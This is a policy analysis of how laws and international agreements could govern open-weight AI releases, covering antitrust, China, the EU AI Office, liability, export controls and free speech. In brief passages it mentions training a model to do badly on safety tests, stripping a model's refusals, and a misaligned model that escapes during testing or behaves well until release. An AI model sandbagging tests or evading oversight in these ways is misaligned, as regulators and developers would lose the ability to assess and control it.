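### When joint restraint breaks the law

A private agreement to withhold weights is risky under American antitrust law because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Each developer can lawfully decide on its own to keep a model closed, but a joint promise to do so limits what customers can buy. In the release game, restraint raises each developer's gain from $40m to $80m. A cartel would want the same result, so a judge who looked only at profits couldn't tell a safety agreement from a plan to keep prices high.

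A safety motive may not be enough to defend an agreement under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers could argue that their agreement covers only a few hazardous models and leaves them free to compete on everything else. That argument is stronger than the engineers' but might still fail.

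The legal risk depends on what the developers agree to do:

- Sharing test methods or warning each other about a flaw carries the least risk, because each developer still decides for itself what to publish.
- A common safety standard is somewhat riskier, particularly if the developers ask hosts to refuse models that fail it. A rival that lost access to Hugging Face could call this a boycott.
- A promise not to publish, or to publish only on agreed dates, carries the most risk.

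Cooperation that would stop a race is the hardest kind to arrange privately. Sharing information is easier and helps more with honest mistakes.

A law that limited dangerous releases would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. It would also provide the penalty that a private promise usually lacks. Congress could instead exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust law. To prevent abuse, the exemption could cover only models that an independent tester has found dangerous, expire after a fixed period and forbid discussion of prices.

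### China's framework and talks with Washington

China's main cybersecurity standards body, TC260, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The framework warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders have trouble auditing them. It calls for research into shared principles for catastrophic AI risks.

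The framework isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. His interviewer says it sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. Such rules can deter ordinary businesses in China, but they won't stop a criminal with a private copy, and Chinese regulators have little power over users abroad.

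According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 also recommends that open-source developers and communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security duties. Such cooperation could be more useful, because a developer can still act before publication.

Foreign governments would find it hard to check whether Chinese developers follow the guidance. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China relies on developers' legal duties, official standards, security assessments and outside testing. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has proposed. An outside test could still provide good evidence if testers from both countries accepted the method.

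Beijing may be willing to restrict open models more than its guidance does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, predicted in the New York Times that China's leaders would never allow the unrestricted release of models they believed had truly dangerous abilities, according to UDN's *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險*. Chinese state media have made a similar argument. A commentary from a social media account of the state broadcaster, reprinted in HK01's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*, relays a proposal to publish basic abilities, limit access to some frontier ones, and require access controls and safety tests for high-risk ones. It argues that China's support for openness doesn't mean every ability should spread without conditions.

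The same commentary strongly opposes American restrictions that target models for being Chinese. It calls for countries to judge a model by its abilities and risks, make their test standards compatible and report serious incidents to each other. Amodei also wants rules that depend on what a model can do and apply wherever it was made. This leaves room for an agreement, although the two sides would still have to decide what counts as high-risk.

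Official talks between the US and China have moved slowly. AI Safety in China noted in late 2025 that the two governments had last held their AI dialogue in May 2024. AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to ClawdBytes (2026), a little-known news site, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries had begun work on a protocol to keep frontier models away from non-state actors. Axios reported that after the two presidents met again in September, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue.

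If Bessent's description is accurate, the protocol has large consequences for open weights, because non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs can download whatever a company publishes. The two countries couldn't keep frontier models from these groups while allowing companies to publish the weights. But the countries might intend only to prevent theft, in which case open release could continue. An incident channel would be useful after an attack, but it wouldn't limit what anyone publishes.

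### The G7 and the Paris summit

In 2023 the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. Developers who follow it test models before release, look for misuse afterwards and protect their weights from theft. An open-weight developer can test its models and collect public reports of misuse, but it can't monitor private copies, and protecting the weights makes sense only until it publishes them.

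The code therefore gives little guidance on when to publish. Since 2025 the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy countries, has collected companies' own accounts of how they follow it. Readers can compare these accounts and ask why a company left something out, but the accounts don't prove that the companies did what they describe.

A larger meeting in Paris in February 2025 produced even less restraint. According to *Beyond the Binary*, sixty-four signatories endorsed developing open-source AI for the public but did not address the most advanced models separately. The United States and Britain did not sign.

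### The case for an international limit

One country's limit on dangerous weights can fail because of a single release elsewhere. In the voting example, one outsider raised the chance of a harmful release from 0.9% to 11%. An international limit would also help with the release game, because Chinese and American developers would have less reason to publish first if they all faced the same penalty.

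The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposes a much broader agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer. It would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how people used them. This would prevent some dangerous weights from being created, so nobody could publish, leak or steal them. The institute accepts that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

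Many people in the AI industry want at least the ability to slow down. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The petition asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Tools for verifying a slowdown might also help to verify a limit on release, though the petition doesn't ask for a ban on open weights.

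Any such limit needs a clear threshold. Tse and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel that considers shared risk thresholds urgently necessary, but add that nobody has yet defined thresholds specifically for open-weight models. A limit based on computing power would have missed the jump in GLM-5.3's cyber ability. Testing for dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but states would need to trust the same tests.

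### Concentrated power and evasion

Opponents worry that a limit would leave the strongest AI in very few hands. In the industry letter on open weights, as Willison quotes it, the signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Many signatories profit from open models, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. A Kenyan hospital that relied on an American service could lose it because of a dispute between other governments.

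Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries have the chips that advanced AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world has 52. Countries without the means to train a leading model can still download one and adapt it. If the United States and China agreed to withhold their best weights, most other countries would have to rent access from them or use older models. An agreement could reduce this harm by guaranteeing access to hosted versions, but that would be less secure than having a copy of the weights, because a foreign government could break its guarantee.

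Evasion is the other main objection. Gomes doubts that any single country's restrictions can contain models that people can copy across borders, and points out that DeepSeek built R1 despite American limits on its access to chips. An international agreement would prevent some evasion, but a country could stay outside it, a company could train its model to do badly on the tests, and a thief could publish the weights anonymously. Weaker developers would also reach the forbidden level eventually as training became cheaper.

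Gomes proposes an international body with a role similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would rely on technical checks in computing hardware and leave weights widely available. Inspectors could check how a developer trained and tested a model before publication, or how a large data centre used its chips. Nuclear inspectors can often account for uranium because it is scarce and physical, but nobody can count the copies of a file, so inspectors couldn't confirm that every copy of a banned model was gone.

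States could agree to keep weights with specified dangerous abilities private for 12 months after a closed model with the same abilities became available, which would be less drastic than a permanent ban. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after such a closed model, so this rule, if it had applied, would have delayed the release by about 300 days. Banks and software companies would have had a year to prepare instead of two months. Other countries would still have received the weights, which answers part of the objection about concentrated power, but the leading closed developers would have had ten more months without that competition.

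Twelve months might be enough to repair most of the software flaws that a new model could find. But if Amodei is right that biological defences would take years, it would be far too short for models with dangerous biological abilities, and states might need a longer delay for those. The rule would also fail as soon as one capable developer ignored it or had its weights stolen. Even so, a delay that most leading developers obeyed could help defenders if they used the several extra months to fix their systems.

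## Who can enforce the rules, and against whom

Any rule about open weights, such as a 12-month delay for dangerous models, depends on somebody enforcing it. Enforcement takes four separate abilities:

- Detect: notice that someone has broken a rule or caused harm.
- Identify: work out which person or company is responsible.
- Reach: bring them before a court or regulator, or seize their assets.
- Stop: prevent further harm, for example by closing an account or blocking a release.

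Authorities had very different results against three hacking campaigns that hit South Korea in 2026. In one, a gang allegedly broke into about 90 organisations, including hospitals, and relied heavily on generative AI from August. Police caught all seven suspects within four months of opening their investigation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. The gang had emailed its victims to demand money and recruited callers on Telegram, which probably gave police more leads than a silent theft would have.

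The attacks on the banks were harder to solve. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool called ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, and was possibly a Chinese speaker who wanted money. But *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early October police still didn't know whether they were looking for one person or a group. By the end of the month, at least 20 financial firms had reported incidents. Many probes of their systems came from North Korean internet addresses, but an official quoted in The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026) warned that attackers can route their traffic through other countries.

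CrowdStrike has identified the group behind the third campaign as China-linked hackers it calls Vapor Panda and has tracked since 2021. In October the group used ARTEX, mainly with DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations worldwide, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. Identifying the group doesn't bring any of its members to court. They may also have run the models on their own hardware, in which case no cloud company could have cut them off.

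The punishment that a wrongdoer expects depends on the first three abilities together:

**Expected punishment = penalty × chance of detection × chance of identification × chance of reaching them**

Suppose the authorities notice 90% of attacks, identify the attacker in 20% of those, and catch 25% of the attackers they identify:

0.90 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 4.5%

Noticing every attack would raise this only to 5%, while identifying twice as many attackers would raise it to 9%. A developer that publishes weights under its own name is easy to identify, so the main difficulty is enforcing the rules against it. Stopping harm can be easier than punishing those responsible, because a cloud company can close an account without learning the customer's real name.

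### What each enforcer can do

| Enforcer | Detect | Identify | Reach | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured people in court | Fair: they notice the harm but may not know that anyone used a model | Poor without police or cloud records | Good against companies at home, poor abroad | Poor: courts mostly award money afterwards |
| State attorneys general | Fair: they receive complaints and can demand documents | Good for companies, poor for attackers | Good in the United States, poor abroad | Fair: a judge can order a company to stop |
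| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Fair, for the same reasons | Good for companies, poor for attackers | Good in the United States, limited abroad | Fair: it can make a company delete its own model |
| Federal security agencies | Good: they have intelligence and warrants | Fair: they can get cloud records | Fair: they can cut off a foreign firm's supplies but rarely arrest its staff | Fair: they can seize servers but not every copy |
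| EU AI Office | Good for developers | Good for developers, but it doesn't pursue criminals | Fair: its fines work on firms with European business | Poor once the weights are public |
| Chinese regulators | Good for services in China | Good for Chinese developers | Good in China, poor elsewhere | Good before release, poor afterwards |

Injured people have the strongest reason to act, but they are the least able to find out what happened. They also face new legal questions. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that no precedent yet decides whether releasing an open-weight model that later enables a large attack is negligent.

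A state attorney general can sue a company without having been injured by it. Only California's attorney general can enforce the state's SB 53, with penalties of up to $1m per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. These sums are small for a developer that gains $100m by publishing. Attorneys general have mostly used general consumer law against AI companies so far. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the company's accuracy claims for an AI product it sold to hospitals. More cases may follow, since Democrats have just won the office from Republicans in five states (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

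The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits, so the agency would have to weigh the benefits of an open release against the harm. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models built with customers' photos. Under the same order, an open-weight developer could delete only its own copy of a model, not the copies others had downloaded.

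Federal security agencies can do more about foreigners. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to that company but doesn't prevent anyone from downloading the models it gives away. This hasn't stopped Chinese developers from publishing models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Zhipu (Z.ai) was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3.

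Chinese regulators have the most power over the developers of the leading open models. They could order DeepSeek or Moonshot to keep a model private, and neither company could move beyond their jurisdiction. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little to restrict weights that foreigners download. The Chinese government also wants Chinese models to spread, which gives its regulators a reason not to block them. If a Chinese citizen misuses a model against foreigners, China's law forbids extraditing that person.

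### The EU's powers since August 2026

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

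The limits are equal for a company with a turnover of €500m. A smaller developer can therefore owe at most €15m for a breach, and if it gained €100m by publishing, it would come out well ahead even if the fine were certain. For the maximum fine to match that gain, the company's turnover would have to be:

€100m ÷ 0.03 = €3.3bn

If the chance of a fine were only 50%, a developer's turnover would have to be €6.7bn. Alibaba is that large, but many open-weight developers are not. Losing European customers could hurt a smaller developer more than the fine.

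The Act can apply to a model even if it is given away. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, a privately published copy of the law, defines making a model available on the market to include free supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Models that reached the market before August 2025 get extra time to comply, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

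The AI Office used its powers within a month, but only to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. cash.ch reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests, and Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies did too. Hardly any open-weight developer could fully answer the question about monitoring.

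Accounts of the AI Office's requests for information differ. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and gives their title as "Simple request for information". By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

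The Commission has also improved its ability to detect breaches. Mätzler reports that it has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers tell it.

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that providers restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power is weakest against weights that people have already downloaded. The developer could close its hosted service in Europe, delete its download page and warn its users, but it could not disable existing copies. Withdrawing GLM-5.3 only days after its release would have come after more than 94,000 downloads. Careful European companies would probably stop using the model to avoid legal trouble, but criminals would keep using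 it.

The Commission therefore needs to act before publication, but it's unclear how early it can. Hardwareluxx reports that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so specialists doubt that it covered the break-in at Hugging Face. But a Commission official thinks the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. That reading would help with a misaligned model that escapes during testing, but not with one that behaves well until its developer publishes it.

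### An attack on a German hospital

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, and an unknown person removes its refusals and posts the altered version. Someone else uses a stolen card to rent chips from an American cloud company, runs the altered model on them and uses it to lock a German hospital's records. Doctors have to postpone an operation, which leaves a patient permanently disabled. The hospital spends €8m on repairs.

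| Who acts | Against whom | What they could get | Where the route stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Chinese developer | Compensation for her injury | She must prove a defect, then collect the money |
| Hospital | Cloud company | Some of its €8m | It must prove that the company was careless |
| German prosecutors | Modifier and attacker | Criminal convictions | They may never learn who did it |
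| FBI | Attacker | Cloud records and an end to the rented service | The attacker may be abroad and have another copy |
| FTC or a state attorney general | Cloud company | An order to change its practices | Harm in Germany gives them little basis to act |
| EU AI Office | Chinese developer | A fine and a market restriction | The developer must have broken its own duties |
| Chinese regulators | Chinese developer | An order to change or stop its releases | Beijing may not want to act, and the copies remain |

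The patient could sue the developer in Germany because she was hurt there. If the model reached the EU market after 9 December 2026, the new product liability rules should apply, and she wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The developer would argue that its model was safe until a stranger altered it. She would reply that safeguards so easy to remove were the defect. Even if she won, a Chinese court would have no treaty obligation to enforce the German judgment. She could collect from a developer with European assets, such as data centres in Frankfurt, but might get nothing from a Beijing start-up that has none.

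The hospital can't use those rules because only individuals can. It could sue the cloud company, which is easy to find and can pay, but it would have to show, for example, that the company ignored a warning about the customer. German law also gives limited protection against purely financial loss.

The cloud company's records are the best lead to the attacker, though they might show only a stolen payment card and an address in a third country. Since 18 August 2026, EU rules have let German prosecutors demand electronic evidence directly from any service provider that does business in the EU. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. It can object if handing over the data would break American law, and a court then decides.

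Finding the modifier might not help much. A person who posts an altered model for free, outside any business, isn't a manufacturer under the product liability rules. Removing refusals also takes far too little computing power to make that person a provider under the AI Act. Prosecutors would have to show that the modifier meant to help criminals, and the hospital would have to sue under ordinary fault rules.

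If the AI Office fined the developer for poor testing, the hospital would get none of the money. The cloud company could help most quickly, by closing the account within minutes of a warning. This might only interrupt the attack, since the attacker could then take the file to another company, but an interruption may be enough to save the hospital's backups.

### Pressure from a distance

Governments that can't reach a foreign developer can try to limit its chips, its training material or its customers.

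Mishcon de Reya explains that export controls suit chips better than software because chips are scarce and traceable, while anyone can copy software at almost no cost. Anthropic argues that chip controls mainly limit what authoritarian governments can build, and reduce misuse indirectly by making it harder to train powerful models beyond the reach of American law. Recent enforcement has been uneven. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. On 16 November the department issued a rule aimed at a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply chips to China, on the Entity List.

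Chip controls do little to prevent misuse of a model that already exists. Researchers estimated that one Vapor Panda intrusion attempt used about 1.4 billion input tokens. At a hypothetical price of $0.30 per million tokens, one attempt would cost $420, and one attempt on each of 200 organisations $84,000. Even if controls doubled the price of computing, a well-funded group could easily afford these attacks.

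Action against distillation could also slow future releases. Anthropic said in October that, with its new defences, copiers could extract 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It now stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation and looks for bulk extraction, and it has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures, and Anthropic itself warns that copiers will move to less protected services. Legal action is harder. Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest claim in most cases, but a contract doesn't bind a developer that never agreed to it. As of October, the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation.

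Limits on government use work differently, because they protect the user. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October with Representative Nick LaLota, a Republican. The bill would go further by keeping Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stopping agencies from buying software that relies on them. An American company that built its product on Qwen could therefore lose its federal customers.

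Zhou reports that a section of the Senate's annual defence bill would cover both Chinese models and models derived from them, including by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. Including derived models would close a gap, but someone still has to recognise them. The House committee warns that people can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin, so an honest supplier might break the rule unknowingly.

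Bills that would ban federal agencies from using AI models from certain countries could reduce harm from a misaligned or sabotaged model inside a government network. They wouldn't reduce misuse by others, such as criminals attacking a hospital, because the bans would apply only to federal agencies. They also wouldn't cover a dangerous American model, since they restrict models by country of origin.

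In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, so a developer could avoid the requirement by publishing its model's weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have narrowed its coverage. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule could have helped against theft and secret transfers, but it would not have addressed misuse of open weights.

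Chip controls and defences against distillation therefore have the best chance of reducing misuse, and only by delaying future models.

### Free speech and published weights

A rule that did cover published weights would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish strong encryption software abroad, including online. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that this violated the free-speech rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption program. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

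In 2001, however, a third appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that code was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The government could make that argument more easily about weights, because programmers can read source code but nobody can learn much from reading trillions of numbers directly. Developers would answer that researchers study weights to understand how models work, and no court has settled the question.

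The form of a rule would affect whether it survives in court. A general requirement to get a licence before publishing any weights resembles the scheme that Bernstein challenged, and courts are especially suspicious of restraints before publication. A narrow ban on releasing models that show dangerous biological skills in testing would have a better chance. Making developers pay damages after an attack would raise fewer difficulties, because they would not need an official's permission to publish.

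Chinese companies can't rely on the First Amendment for what they publish from China, but Americans who want to download it might. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in January 2025 the court unanimously upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market, largely because of the data the app collected. That reasoning fits open weights less well than a Chinese company's hosted service, because a private copy of Kimi needn't send any data to China.

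### State laws, federal law and the new Congress

A federal statute can override state law. A president's order can't do this alone, but it can pressure states. In December 2025 Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to sue over state AI laws, and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws he considered onerous. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement claiming that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

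This pressure has had effects without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any judge ruled on the suits against the original. In Utah, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and the bill died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes.

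Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to keep control of fraud, deepfakes and children's safety (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In the same debate, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Fiefia's division suits open weights quite well, since a model published in California is available in Utah the same day. But it leaves a gap in the rules on catastrophic risks until Congress passes a law.

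The FRONTIER Act could fill or widen this gap. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its original text would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If courts applied that ban to all developers, a smaller open-weight developer might escape both federal and state rules. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve stricter state laws. Both versions would preserve general laws, so people hurt by a model could still sue for negligence.

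The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and they could use subpoenas to obtain test results that developers have kept private. Passing laws will be harder because most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

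Chip controls have support from both parties. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to replace him, favour adding them to this year's defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the best chips or using them remotely.
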